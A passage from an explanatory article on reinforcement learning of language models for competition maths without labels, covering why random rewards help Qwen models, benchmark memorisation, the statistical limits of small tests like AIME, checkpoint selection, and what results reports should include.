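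Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability. Once a fragment's probability has fallen past the limit, only rewards that push it back up have an effect, and once it has risen past the limit, only rewards that push it down do. With a 20% limit, a fragment with probability 0.5 can cross both bounds, 0.4 and 0.6, so the upward and downward pushes balance. A fragment at 0.85 can't cross its upper bound of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1, so random rewards push it up on average. This strengthens the model's existing habits, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python code.

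*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists this explanation alongside two others, memorised benchmarks and the general strength of the model, and describes the question as open. An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates the explanation based on general strength. Two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, only 5 billion training tokens apart, learned from the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The quality of the solutions can't explain the difference, so something about the model's stage of training must matter.

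The practical control is to repeat the training with the information removed and everything else unchanged. For TTRL, that means rewarding the same fraction of solutions at random. CANON's control put a placeholder with no content in the copy's prompt, and this raised AMC accuracy by only 0.6 points. The full CANON method improved accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five benchmarks, including models from three families other than Qwen. Gemma-4-E4B gained 15.4 points on AIME 2024, while LFM2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, lost 3.1 points on MATH500.

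### Memorised benchmarks

Mingqi Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall questions it saw before. They gave models the first 60% of each question's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
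| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only that first part. TTRL's gains with Qwen2.5-Math are largest on these benchmarks.

To test their explanation, Mingqi Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This shows that random rewards aren't a general way to improve the model, but arithmetic is very different from competition maths, so it doesn't settle what happened on MATH-500.

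They report similar memorisation in Qwen3, the model family used for most of the CANON results. Gkountouras and colleagues checked that their training questions didn't overlap with the held-out tests, but those tests could still have been in Qwen3's original training data. Their more useful check is AIME 2026, which is newer than any of their models. On 29 of its problems, training on AMC raised single-sample accuracy from 36.1% to 37.1%, compared with a gain of 7 points on AIME 2024. Vote accuracy rose from 51.7% to 58.6%, or two questions. This is too few questions to show whether AIME 2024 overstated the method's gains, but the smaller single-sample gain is a reason to ask for larger tests that are newer than the model.

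### How much a small test can show

CANON's vote accuracy on AIME 2024 rose 3.3 points, a net gain of one question, because three majority answers became right and two became wrong. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the true change could plausibly lie between −11 and +18. If one majority answer in six switches between right and wrong, as here, a test needs about 600 questions for a 3.3-point gain to be twice its standard error.

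Single-sample accuracy varies less, because each question contributes a fraction instead of a 0 or a 1. It still depends on which questions are in the test, and a paired bootstrap measures how much. The bootstrap draws 30 questions at random from the test's 30, allowing repeats, computes the difference in accuracy between the two models on that draw, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval. For CANON's 12.1-point gain on AIME 2024, the interval runs from 5.3 to 19.8 points.

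That interval leaves out random variation between training runs, which moved CANON's AIME 2024 score by up to 3.6 points, so a report also needs results from repeated runs.

### Choosing the checkpoint

In the run on 339 questions, TTRL's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 41.4% at step 220 and fell to 39.4% by the end. Reporting the peak would shrink CANON's lead over TTRL from 2.3 points to 0.3, but finding the peak requires the answers to AIME 2024, which a user without labels doesn't have. Choosing the peak over the final checkpoint can also change which method ranks higher. On AMC, SCRL beat TTRL-Guard by 71.0% to 70.5% at the final step, but TTRL-Guard's best checkpoint, at 71.6%, beat all of SCRL's.

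As with cutoffs, picking the best score inflates results even when the model hasn't improved. If accuracy is flat and each test has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 checkpoints will score about 1.6 points too high on average. The leak can also favour a baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, *What If Consensus Lies?* reports TTRL's peak scores from before its accuracy collapsed, which makes TTRL look better than it would at the end of the run.

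### What a report should state

- The original model's single-sample and vote accuracy, with the number of samples, using the prompt, temperature, token limit and answer extraction that suit it best.
- The trained model's scores under the same settings, including its vote accuracy and the share of questions it solves at least once in 16, 32 and 64 samples.
- Which questions the model trained on, how many passes it made, and whether it answered before or after training on each question.
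- How many majority answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong.
- Results on questions outside the training set, including a benchmark newer than the model, with several hundred questions if possible.
- The result of the same training with random or empty signals.
- Results for at least two model families.
- Intervals from resampling the questions, and the scores of at least three training runs.
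- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, fixed in advance, and the score at the final step.
- The total number of solutions sampled and the GPU-hours, beside the cost of simply voting.
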